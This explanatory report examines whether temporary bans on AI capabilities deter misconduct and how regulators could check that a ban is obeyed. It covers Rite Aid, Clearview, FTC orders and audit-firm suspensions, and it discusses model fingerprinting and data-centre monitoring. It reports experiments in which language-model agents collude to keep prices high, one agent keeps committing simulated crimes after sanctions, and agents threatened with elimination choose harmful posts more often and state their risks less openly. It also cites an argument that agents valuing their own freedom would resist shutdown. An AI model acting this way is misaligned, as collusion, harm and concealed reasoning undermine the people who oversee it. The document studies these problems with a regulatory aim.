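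The deterrent effect of a ban is also limited because a ban can't take away more than the capability is worth. If the chance of a ban is one in ten, even a permanent one would not deter this firm from misconduct that gains it more than $20 million.

Delay also weakens the threat. If the ban starts three years after the misconduct, it costs the firm $58 million instead of $79 million, as valued when the firm decides whether to misbehave. Rite Aid had begun scanning faces by 2012 but did not receive its ban until 2024.

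### When a fine works better

If a firm has already dropped the capability, it earns no yearly profit from it, so the formula gives an expected cost of zero. Rite Aid had switched off its system before the FTC acted, and Clearview had already left the Illinois police market. Such a firm loses only the option to return. If it had a one-in-20 chance of returning to the capability worth $20 million a year, a five-year ban would cost it about $4 million. With a one-in-ten chance of a ban, the expected cost is $400,000.

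A serious weakness of bans is that a firm could misuse a capability while it is profitable and give it up once an investigation begins. A fine can still take the money the firm has made. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, a fine would have to exceed $150 million to deter a gain of $15 million. A ban on the $20 million capability would have to last almost 14 years to cost the firm as much, and its customers would lose the service throughout.

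A ban works better than a fine if the law caps fines at a low level or if, as in Rite Aid's case, the agency may have no way to obtain one. The cost of a ban also rises with what the firm earns from the technology, and the regulator doesn't need to know that figure. Five years without facial recognition costs a company that earns $200 million a year from it ten times as much as one that earns $20 million. Neither penalty does much to a firm that is about to go bankrupt.

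The model assumes that someone at the firm weighs the gain from misbehaviour against the penalty. A company that never checks its system's accuracy, as the FTC alleged of Rite Aid, may not know it is doing anything wrong, and so has no reason to make that comparison. Managers may also take the gain as a bonus and leave before the ban begins. One answer is to punish them personally. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an Australian price-fixing case in which two waste companies paid fines and their former chief executives were each banned from managing corporations for five years.

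### What research on corporate crime has found

No study appears to have isolated the deterrent effect of a ban on AI. Isolating it would be hard with so few cases, especially as the two best-known firms had largely stopped the banned conduct before their bans. A researcher would have to look at other companies, for example by testing whether American retailers cut back on facial recognition after the Rite Aid order more than retailers in countries where the FTC has no power.

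The nearest evidence comes from research on corporate crime in general, and it gives little support for relying on punishment alone. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of laws, inspections, penalties and other official measures, and found that penalties had no consistent deterrent effect on companies or the individuals within them. Ten estimates from studies that compared companies at a single point in time gave an average correlation of 0.08 between punishment and better behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The margin of error ran from −0.02 to 0.18, so there may be no effect. Two estimates from studies that followed companies over time pointed slightly the other way, at −0.05.

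Combining several types of sanction worked better. Six company-level estimates of the effect averaged 0.11, which is small but statistically significant. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), by the same team, drew on 80 estimates from 58 studies and found the same pattern. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and only in some types of study. The team recommended regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element, alongside other measures. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016), a reply by a leading scholar of business regulation, praised the work as diligent but saw limits in most of the underlying tests.

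These averages may overstate or understate deterrence. Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker designs reported stronger deterrence, which suggests that better studies would find less. But regulators tend to punish the worst companies, which are also the most likely to offend again. Simply comparing punished and unpunished companies can therefore make a penalty look ineffective even if the punished companies would have behaved worse without it.

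The reviews also combined penalties and gave no separate result for bans. Their evidence is old, because the search for studies for the 2014 review took place in the summer of 2012. The team registered an update in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020), and a database of reviews still lists the update as ongoing.

The finding about combinations is the most useful one for AI bans. It gives some support to an order like Rite Aid's, which added testing, staff training and yearly certification to the ban, and less to the Illinois order, which had no inspections or reporting.

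More recently, *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) examined repeat offending by reviewing 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, some offended often and others not at all. If a small group of companies accounts for much of the misconduct, a threat that deters the average company may not deter that group. Kluin and colleagues also warn that heavy-handed regulation can provoke defiance, and that nobody knows how civil, administrative and criminal action together affect a company's later conduct.

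### Companies that broke earlier FTC orders

The FTC has brought repeat cases against both Facebook and Twitter. Facebook accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken it. This was the FTC's largest privacy penalty at the time, equal to about one month of the company's revenue. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of not fully complying with the stricter order that came with the settlement. Meta disputed the accusation.

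Twitter accepted an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2011, after hackers gained control of its administrative systems. From 2013 to 2019 it asked users for telephone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target adverts. In 2022 it paid $150 million to settle the FTC's charge that this broke the order.

Neither company was under a ban. Their orders required them to be honest about privacy and to run security or privacy programmes. Whether a company has met those requirements is more open to dispute than whether it has used facial recognition. It is also easier to breach such general duties by accident than to breach a ban by installing hundreds of forbidden cameras.

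The two cases show that a 20-year order with penalties for each violation can fail to make a large company comply. Rite Aid's alleged breach of its 2010 order would be another failure. How often such orders fail is unclear from these cases. Many other companies under FTC orders have not been publicly accused of violating them, either because they obeyed or because nobody noticed that they hadn't.

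### Bans on audit firms

Authorities in other fields often exclude offenders for a fixed term. Idowu and colleagues cite the World Bank, which barred one company from its projects for two years over collusion and fraud at airports in Madagascar, and another for four and a half years over collusion and corruption in a rural development project in the Philippines. The best evidence of how such bans affect companies comes from auditing, because listed companies must name their auditors, so researchers can count the clients who leave a banned firm.

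In May 2006 Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), to stop auditing its larger corporate clients for two months from July. According to Accountancy Age's *PwC’s Japanese firm forced to suspend audit work* (2006), this was the first decision of its kind. Police had arrested three of the firm's auditors on suspicion of knowingly approving five years of false accounts at the cosmetics company Kanebo, and the agency blamed lax internal controls. ChuoAoyama had over 2,000 clients, including Toyota, Sony and Nippon Steel.

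Clients began to leave ChuoAoyama before its suspension started. The cosmetics company Shiseido moved to a rival, KPMG Azsa, according to *ChuoAoyama faces uncertain future as clients defect to rivals* (The Japan Times, 2006). About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients eventually left, according to Skinner and Srinivasan's *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave.

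The firm in the earlier example, which makes $20 million a year, would lose about $3 million in profit during a two-month ban. If it then lost a quarter of its profit for good, that would add a further $49 million. The loss would be smaller if the firm found new customers. Even so, a short ban can be a heavy penalty if it makes customers try a competitor.

It is less clear that the ban caused the departures. Shiseido's spokesman said the company had been considering a change before the order, and that the auditor's role in the Kanebo affair had contributed to its decision. Skinner and Srinivasan interpret the departures as evidence that clients care about an auditor's reputation. The fraud, the arrests and the suspension all damaged that reputation within a few months, so nobody can say how many clients would have left if the auditor had been fined instead of suspended.

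After the suspension, ChuoAoyama changed its name to Misuzu, was caught up in another accounting scandal and closed in 2007. Murase, Numata and Takeda found in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that clients more concerned about their reputation tended to leave Misuzu. The suspension alone did not close the firm, but it meant Misuzu had fewer clients when the next scandal came.

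PwC's global network fared better than its Japanese affiliate. In mid-June 2006, two weeks before the suspension began, PwC set up a new audit firm in Japan called Arata, which let clients leave the punished firm and stay with PwC. *ChuoAoyama starts its partial penalty period* (The Japan Times, 2006) reports that the insurer Millea Holdings chose Arata for the suspension period and that Toyota was considering a move. The Rite Aid order binds subsidiaries and any business the company controls, but similar wording might not have prevented these moves, because ChuoAoyama did not control Arata.

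Eighteen years later, China's finance ministry imposed a longer ban on another member of the PwC network. In September 2024 it suspended PwC Zhong Tian, the network's firm in mainland China, for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande. The ministry and the securities regulator also imposed financial penalties totalling 441 million yuan, or about $62 million. Dozens of clients left that year, many of them before the suspension began. In the spring, for example, the oil company PetroChina withdrew its plan to reappoint the firm. As in Japan, the scandal and the expected ban together drove clients away.

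A later ban on another PwC member firm is weak evidence that the Japanese ban failed to deter misbehaviour, because the member firms are legally separate and have different partners and regulators. The client losses show how much a ban can hurt a firm, but they do not show whether it made other auditors more careful.

### How far the audit cases apply to AI

An audit is worth buying because investors trust the firm that signs it. Buyers of an AI system can often test it, and may keep using a good one even if its supplier is disgraced. An AI company would therefore probably lose a smaller share of its customers after a scandal than ChuoAoyama did.

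The suspended work was also the core of an audit firm's business. By contrast, facial recognition was a small part of a drugstore chain's business, and Illinois was only one of the states where Clearview could sell to the police. The threat of a similar ban would matter much more to a company that earns most of its money from the capability it could lose.

A general-purpose AI developer lies in between. If an authority barred it from offering one capability, such as finding flaws in software, customers who needed that capability would have to buy it from a competitor. Some might then move the rest of their work there too, to avoid paying two suppliers. This loss of customers is the part of the audit experience most likely to be repeated, though it depends on competitors having an equally good product and no ban of their own.

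### Can the threat of suspension influence an AI system itself?

So far the threat has been aimed at a company, but AI agents now take many actions without a person approving each one, so it might be possible to deter the agent directly. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that this would work. People fear fines and prison because they value money and freedom. An AI agent values neither by default, so it is unclear why losing them would change what it does.

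A developer could try to build in such values, but Kolt argues that this might backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down, and shutting it down is one of the main ways to stop harm. He also points out that agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than a lack of motivation, as when a customer service agent misstates the company's refund policy.

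Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to these doubts. Nearly all used fines, lost points or deleted posts as the penalty, and only one included a real suspension.

### An experiment with fines and suspensions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which two language-model agents each ran a firm. Both firms could make the same two products, and each product's price fell as their combined output of it rose. In each round the agents chose how much to produce, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Agents in such markets often learn to divide the market by each specialising in one product, which keeps prices high without any explicit agreement.

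The researchers used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs. They ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. The first did not forbid collusion. The second prohibited it in the agents' instructions but attached no penalties. Under the third, software monitored the market for signs of collusion and punished the firms, first with a warning and then with fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm for a fixed period, such as five rounds, during which the firm produced nothing.

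| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written prohibition only | 44.4% | 3.0 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 1.8 |

The written prohibition made little difference, while the penalties reduced severe collusion from 45 runs to five and worked in all six pairings. This does not contradict Kolt, because the designers had instructed the agents to pursue profit, which gave them a reason to avoid fines that reduced it.

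The result is much more informative about fines than about suspension. The software imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firm had not colluded for enough rounds in a row. At least 78 of the 90 runs had no suspensions, so being suspended cannot explain most of the improvement.

The threat of suspension might still have helped. In every round, the agents read a notice that violations could lead to "financial penalties or temporary suspension", so the experiment can't separate the effect of threatening fines from that of threatening suspensions. The notices also told the agents how to regain good standing, for example by making both products, and that advice may also have had an effect. A clearer test would use four versions of the market: one with fines only, one with suspensions only, one with both and one with only the advice.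 Fines and suspensions would have to carry the same expected loss.

If the software suspends one of the two firms in this market, the other has a monopoly, which is the outcome the rules were meant to prevent. A regulator who suspended one of a few AI suppliers would face a milder version of the same problem.

### An agent that ignored its penalties

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten agents, all running on one of xAI's Grok models. The agents could work, talk, vote and commit four kinds of crime: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. If another agent reported a crime and the report was proved, the offender lost points but was not suspended.

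In the part of the experiment where agents could file reports from anywhere, the software imposed 57 sanctions in ten runs. After 49 of them, the sanctioned agent committed another crime before the run ended, with a median wait of one hour of game time. Agents acted once an hour, so an offender typically reoffended at its next opportunity. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the sanctions and committed 86 per cent of the crimes. Its character profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. Offenders later committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

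Anchor's record is weaker support for Kolt than it looks, because the penalties were too small to deter even a calculating offender. An act of intimidation earned 80 points, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proved. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so the expected loss was about 69 points even when every accurate report led to a sanction. The researchers themselves estimated that crime still brought a net gain. Becker's model predicted deterrence only if the penalty exceeded about 240 points.

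The nine other agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record of every action made proof certain. They may have responded to the greater risk, but they had also read in their instructions that a reported crime would always be proved, and reading this might have had the same effect by itself. Each version was run five times, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

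Blocking the crimes worked much better than punishing them. When the software blocked every attempt, there were no crimes in eight runs, although Anchor tried 109 times. This is incapacitation, which works even if the agent keeps trying. But it has to cover alternative crimes too. In one run the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and the agents turned to punching once they had used up their allowance of intimidation. All three researchers had helped design the blocking system, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

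### Threats attached to the wrong goal

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment that agents react to the threat of having their posts removed. In each round, an agent chose a picture to post in an online community and earned points if it was popular. Some pictures were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or false claims about a real person. The instructions warned that harmful posts might be taken down.

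When the researchers told agents that they would be eliminated if they missed an earnings target, all ten models chose harmful pictures more often. The rate rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and from 39 to 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The increase began in the first round, before the agents had suffered any losses. The threat was tied to earnings, not misconduct, so the agents pursued earnings. A suspension for causing harm might reduce harmful choices, but the experiment did not include one.

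The agents' stated reasons also changed. When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful picture, it mentioned a risk or harm every time without the threat, but only 43 per cent of the time with it. A penalty that makes an agent less open about its reasons could make misconduct harder to spot.

The agents seem to have been pursuing whatever target they had, for themselves or for someone else, rather than acting out of fear of elimination. In a further test, three models advised a client instead of playing for themselves. They had no stake of their own, yet they recommended harmful pictures even more often, by about nine percentage points. This fits Kolt's view that an agent has no natural interest in its own survival.

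Deleting a post did not improve behaviour either. In competitions between agents, the rate of harmful choices stayed high in the rounds after a deletion. The agent lost only one post and could carry on, so this is weak evidence of how agents would react to losing access altogether.

### Rules that weaker models keep breaking

Kolt's point about competence also has some support. *Business Arena* (2026), a test in which models run a shop in a simulated marketplace, imposed heavy fines for trading without the required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received no fines. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650.

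If the fines had been enough to teach these models to comply, the models should have stopped acting without the required approvals after the first few fines. They may not have connected the fines with the missing approvals, or may not have kept track of which approvals they needed. A longer suspension would not fix either problem. The results don't show whether the fines helped the stronger models, because those models might have followed the rules anyway.

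### What a suspended model can learn

Unlike a person, a language model normally does not remember a suspension, because using the model does not change its parameters. It can respond to a past penalty only if someone retrains it or gives it a record of the penalty, such as the notices in the market experiment.

Penalties that form part of the training work differently. Idowu and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which simple pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high. When the researchers added a penalty for prices above the market average, collusion fell as the penalty rose, and almost disappeared at the highest penalties, because each penalty altered what the programs learned. A regulator's suspension would have that effect on a frontier model only if the developer trained the model against the behaviour that led to the suspension.

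Idowu and colleagues propose temporary exclusion as one possible penalty for AI agents, along with removing access to particular tools. They also see a basic difficulty in punishing an agent. If a platform suspended "Model A", the developer could change it by 1 per cent and bring it back as "Model A.1" with a clean record. An order that binds the company and defines the banned capability by what it does, as the order against Rite Aid did, would cover both versions.

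## Can anyone check that a ban is being obeyed?

A ban has little force if nobody can tell whether the firm is obeying it. A firm that obeys a strict order is in effect making four claims:

- It no longer offers the product.
- It does not use the capability itself.
- It has deleted the model, if the order required this.
- No other company supplies the capability in its place, either to the firm or to the firm's customers.

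Checking whether the product is on offer is easiest, because a checker can act as a customer without the firm's permission. A forbidden sale also leaves evidence with the buyer. If Clearview sold searches to an Illinois police force, the force would have a contract, invoices and emails, and public bodies often have to release such records.

AI use inside a firm is much harder to see. Rite Aid could keep its ordinary security cameras, and shoppers cannot tell by looking at one whether software is matching faces. Clearview still runs its database for customers elsewhere, and its settlement with the ACLU lets it search the database internally as part of its government work, for example for testing. Finding the system running would therefore not show that Clearview had broken the ban, and a checker would have to find out who has had access to it.

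A checker can rule out outside supply only by looking at companies that the order may not bind. Deletion is the hardest claim to test because, although a surviving copy proves a breach, a search that finds none is only weak evidence that every copy is gone.

### What the firm must report

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Rite Aid relies mainly on statements from the company. Rite Aid had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed its images and anything derived from them. After a year, it had to give the agency a sworn report detailing how it was complying with each provision, including the ban.

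The chief executive's yearly certificate does not prove that the company obeyed the ban. It must state that the company has corrected or disclosed every material breach it knows of. A company that scanned faces for a month and then stopped might argue that it had corrected the breach and need not disclose it. The chief executive may also rely on what others in the company say, and so could unknowingly certify something false.

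For 20 years Rite Aid must create records that show whether it is complying, and it must keep each one for five years. These records include customers' complaints and anything that tends to show a breach. The company must also record who worked on matters the order covers and why any of them left, which would help the FTC find former employees willing to talk. Because the ban also lasts five years, Rite Aid could lawfully discard the earliest records soon after the ban ends, possibly before an investigator hears of a breach.

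The FTC can demand more sworn reports, records and testimony at 14 days' notice. It can interview any employee who agrees, and its staff may pose as customers or suppliers. An undercover customer would learn little about face matching, since people being scanned see no sign of it, but an investigator posing as a software supplier might learn more.

Staff and customers can complain, but the order does little to help them notice or report a breach of the ban. Rite Aid must give a copy of the order to its directors and to the managers responsible for matters it covers, and obtain signed receipts, so they would know that face matching was forbidden. However, the order gives staff no channel for reporting breaches. The notices and complaint procedure for shoppers apply to systems that Rite Aid runs lawfully, so a shopper scanned in secret would receive no notice and would not know to complain.

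The six groups that sued Clearview receive no such reports. Clearview gave up the right to argue that they lack standing (the legal right to bring a case), but the groups would have to look outside the company for evidence of a breach.

### What outside assessors missed at Facebook

An outside assessor is supposed to check compliance so that a firm isn't vouching for itself. The best-known test of this idea began in 2011, when Facebook and Google each agreed to FTC privacy orders requiring an assessment every two years for 20 years.

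The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls three times and each time concluded that they were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). The third assessment covered the two years to February 2017 and found no problems. EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy, pointed out that Cambridge Analytica had by then harvested the personal data of 87 million users. Facebook knew of the transfer, but the public version of the assessment does not make clear whether the company had told PwC.

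PwC had noticed a related weakness in 2013. Facebook let makers of phones and other devices retrieve users' profile data, and PwC warned that Facebook had little evidence that it checked how they handled privacy settings. Facebook responded by changing the control that PwC tested, so that device makers only had to agree to its data use policy. PwC reported no exceptions in its next two assessments. The order allowed this change because Facebook chose the standard it had to meet.

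Emails that EPIC obtained show that FTC staff also questioned whether the 2015 and 2017 assessments had examined the effect of Facebook's acquisitions on its privacy programme. But the FTC reopened its investigation only in March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal became public. Similarly, the FTC sued Google after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, although PwC had given Google's privacy programme a clean report.

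PwC's next report on Facebook was far more critical. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* says PwC could not complete the work, but would have concluded that the controls were not working well enough. PwC delivered this report in June 2019, more than a year after the FTC had reopened its investigation, so PwC was confirming a failure that journalists had already exposed.

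Later that year the FTC's chairman, Joe Simons, told a senator that the agency had "effectively removed" Facebook's assessor by declining to approve it again, according to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019). A new order in 2020 gave the next assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, a larger role. In July 2021 Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. In May 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it accused Facebook of breaching the new order. An outside assessor with a larger role can evidently find faults, but the FTC took almost two years to act on them publicly.

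### Why the assessments were weak

Gray (2018), a fellow at a Stanford Law School research centre, gives the most detailed criticism in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*. Gray explains that Google and Facebook chose attestations, a type of review in which managers state what controls the company has and the assessor looks for evidence that those statements are true. If the managers overlook a risk, the assessor is likely to overlook it too. Gray also quotes a security expert who criticised a similar process for letting the company set its own standard.

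Google's assessment covered seven general points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The public version of the 2012 report was 22 pages long, though Google had dozens of products. Neither Google's nor Facebook's assessment appeared to trace where users' data went. Gray worked from redacted copies, so some of the missing analysis may have been in the redacted parts.

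The difference between reading a policy and testing it is especially important for a ban. Gray gives the example of one reviewer who checks that a company has a rule against weak passwords and another who tries to set a weak password. At Rite Aid, the first reviewer would confirm that the chain had a policy against facial recognition, while the second would trace the pictures from a shop's cameras to see what software received them.

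A favourable assessment can protect a firm that deserves punishment. FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in a 2015 dissent that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. But the FTC has also punished poor assessments. In 2017 it accused the company Upromise of submitting assessments that were too narrow.

The Rite Aid order addresses several of these criticisms. The FTC must approve the assessor, who may not rely primarily on managers' statements and must report how many hours each team member worked. But these rules cover only information security, not the facial recognition ban, and the FTC still automatically receives only the first assessment.

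Gray suggests that assessors report directly to the FTC and that the agency support people who report violations. A regulator could also employ its own auditors, who would not depend on the firm they audit for their next contract, though the regulator would have to pay for them. California's privacy regulator has an audits unit, which is considering whether to test companies' systems from the outside or through live test accounts, IAPP reported.

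### Sending test requests to a public service

A checker who wants to know whether a service still offers a banned capability can proceed in four steps:

1. Turn the order's definition into requests that require the capability.
2. Open ordinary customer accounts.
3. Send the requests at irregular intervals.
4. Have people judge whether the answers show the capability, and save the evidence.

The number of requests determines how rare a breach the checker can detect. Suppose the service still carries out a fraction p of forbidden requests. The chance that n independent requests reveal at least one breach is:

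1 − (1 − p)^n

If the service carries out one forbidden request in 100, a checker who sends 300 has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If it carries out one in 1,000, the checker needs to send about 3,000 for the same chance.

These figures assume that people judge every answer correctly. The real error rate varies between bans, because it depends on how clearly each order defines the banned capability. The checker needs only the access a customer has, so the method cannot reveal a feature offered only to selected clients. It could also miss a breach if the service detected the tests and answered them differently. A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, because the saved answer directly shows a breach.

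### Testing which model a provider is running

A firm or reseller could withdraw a banned model and keep running it under another name. Researchers have developed tests for a related problem, in which a provider charges for an expensive model but secretly answers with a cheaper one.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that language models have favourites. Asked to pick a number or a colour at random, a model chooses some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The test works as follows:

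1. The auditor puts five such questions to a trusted copy of the model, 1,000 times each, and counts the answers. These counts are the model's fingerprint.
2. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect service 50 times each.
3. For each question, a chi-squared test measures how far the two sets of counts differ beyond what chance would explain.
4. The auditor combines the five results into one probability and flags the service if it is 5 per cent or less.

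The researchers tried this on 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the four they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. But each average covered 15 substitutes and only one honest service, so the test could wrongly flag the honest service almost 8 per cent of the time and still be right 99.5 per cent of the time overall. Its designers aimed for a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent. Changing a service's settings, such as by adding a hidden instruction to the model, can also trigger a false alarm.

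A provider might substitute another model for only some requests, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this case. The auditor sends 200 different prompts, then runs a separate copy of the claimed model over each reply to measure how surprising that model would find the text. The score for a reply is:

z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √Σσ²

Here s is how surprising each token was, H is the average surprise under the model's predictions at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. The sums run over all the tokens in the reply. A high score means the claimed model would have been unlikely to write the reply.

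Honest providers use different settings, which can shift the scores of all their replies. To correct for this, the auditor adjusts the assumed temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, until the batch's scores centre on zero. If a provider has mixed in replies from another model, some of those replies should still score high. The auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest provider would be likely to produce.

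Across 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When a different model wrote a tenth of the replies, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. In one combination, the test never detected the substitute, which was an earlier release of the claimed model running on its developer's own platform. Even when that release wrote a quarter of the replies, the test detected it only 7 per cent of the time. The auditor also needs the claimed model's parameters, so outsiders can use this method only on open-weight models.

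Models differ in which tools they choose for a task when acting as agents, which gives another clue to a model's identity. *AgentProv* (2026) compares those choices with a trusted reference, and it detected when one model was substituted for another in all 630 pairs tested. The paper warns that tests based on text alone can wrongly flag an honest provider of agent services. More generally, many methods assume privileged access, but outside auditors usually see only what a customer sees, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

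These tests identify a particular model, so a firm under a time-limited ban on a capability could pass all of them by training a new model with that capability. They are more useful for checking whether a reseller is still running a model that was ordered deleted. The authority would have to take the fingerprint before the firm destroyed the model. In Miao and colleagues' method, the fingerprint is only a table of answer counts, so the authority could keep it without keeping the model.

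A flag from such a test should prompt an inquiry, because it isn't enough to prove wrongdoing. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, an authority that tested 100 honest resellers would wrongly flag about five of them. Repeating the test with fresh requests would clear those flagged by chance, but an honest reseller with unusual settings might fail every time.

### Inspecting usage logs

An inspector needs internal records to check AI use inside a firm. The inspector lists the systems that could provide the capability, obtains their logs, and searches them for requests or data transfers that fit the banned use. Finally, the inspector compares the logs with records the firm doesn't control, such as a supplier's invoices or a cloud company's bills.

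Some of these logs already exist. The Rite Aid order requires the chain to log and monitor activity on all its networks for security. An FTC inspector could search those logs for pictures sent from shop cameras to a face-matching service.

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for this kind of log inspection. The result depends mostly on whether the logs are complete, which the inspector cannot tell from the logs alone. Reading them can also invade other people's privacy, since a chatbot's logs may contain its users' medical or legal questions. An order could reduce this problem by letting an independent inspector search a random sample and report only suspected breaches.

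### Checking what a data centre has computed

A more ambitious idea is to monitor the chips themselves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments might do this to enforce an international agreement to restrain AI. They would first locate AI chips and gather them in known data centres. Monitoring devices would then check whether the chips were training a model or running one, and whether that work was permitted. Inspectors or tamper-proof cameras would watch for physical interference.

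In principle, an inspector could also rerun a random sample of the jobs a data centre had declared on a trusted machine and compare the results. The comparison would have to allow for small differences, because chips do not always produce exactly the same output. Rerunning declared jobs would not reveal jobs that the operator had left out, so the inspector would also need a separate measurement of how much work the chips had done.

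According to Barnett, monitoring mechanisms have not yet advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations, so there is no record of how often they would be wrong in everyday use. They also require far more access than the other methods, because somebody has to install and protect equipment inside the data centre. If governments did not trust the equipment, they could switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but it would also stop every other service running on them.

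A ban on one capability would still be hard to check, for two reasons. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, so an inspector could miss a small installation. A general-purpose model can also do both permitted and forbidden work, so even a perfect record of which model had run would not show what people had used it for, unless the inspector could also see their requests.

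### Why deletion is hard to prove

A model is a set of files, so it is easy to copy. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett notes that ordinary training also creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save versions along the way. Even a tamper-proof log of the training would not prove that every copy had been deleted, since someone might have extracted the parameters from the hardware without leaving an entry. Barnett therefore calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

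Barnett is concerned with rival governments and models that could cause a catastrophe, so even one hidden copy would be unacceptable. A consumer protection agency can accept more risk. It can inspect the servers and backups it knows about, compare them with an inventory, and require someone to swear that no other copies exist. That person could be prosecuted for lying. A company gains little from a hidden copy without using it, and regular use would involve employees, computers and probably customers. For an ordinary commercial model, checking for use can therefore partly make up for the lack of proof that every copy was deleted.

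When other companies confirmed that they had deleted Rite Aid's images, the chain had to forward their replies to the FTC within ten days. The order did not require anyone to check that the replies were true.

A firm might offer to keep its model and remove only the influence of the unlawful data, a process called machine unlearning. An auditor can't confirm the removal from the finished model alone, because training with and without a particular record can produce the same parameters, as Thudi and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022). The auditor has to check the procedure the firm followed.

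In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that a dishonest firm could pass either of two common checks on unlearning while its model retained information from the data it was supposed to unlearn. In one check, people plant marked examples in the training data and later test whether the model still reacts to them. In the other, the firm gives an auditor a record of its unlearning steps to reproduce. An authority that accepts unlearning instead of deletion would need to supervise the work as it happens.

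### A checklist for an imaginary ban

Suppose a company's chatbot has given people dangerous advice about doses of medicine. An authority bars the company for two years from offering or using AI that gives personal medical advice, and orders it to delete the specialised model behind the chatbot. Staff on the company's telephone helpline also used that model.

| What the authority wants to know | How it could check | Could it verify this today? |
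|---|---|---|
| The public chatbot no longer gives such advice | Send 300 varied questions a month from ordinary accounts | Yes, if the chatbot would answer at least one in 100 |
| No selected client still has access | Compare contracts and income with the list of active accounts, and question clients | Mostly, if the records are complete |
| Helpline staff no longer use the capability | Inspect software and network logs, review a sample of calls and interview staff | Partly, because staff could use their own devices |
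| No other company's AI is advising the helpline | Examine payments to suppliers and ask the suppliers for confirmation | Partly, because the supplier may be outside the authority's reach |
| No reseller is running the old model | Compare resellers' services with a fingerprint of the model | Partly, because a flag needs further investigation |
| The company has deleted every copy it has listed | Inspect servers and backups, and obtain a sworn statement | Mostly |
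| No unlisted copy exists | No reliable method | No |

The authority would have to prepare for some of these checks before the ban began. It can take the model's fingerprint only while the model exists. The order should also make the company keep its logs for longer than two years, so that an inspector who hears of a breach in the final month can still check the logs from the first. The order needs examples of what counts as personal medical advice. Without them, the company and the testers could disagree about whether the chatbot breaks the ban when it tells someone to ask a pharmacist before doubling a dose.

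## What did the June 2026 suspension of two frontier models show?

In June 2026, a letter from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models worldwide, three days after releasing them. Italy's 2023 order had stopped ChatGPT only in Italy.

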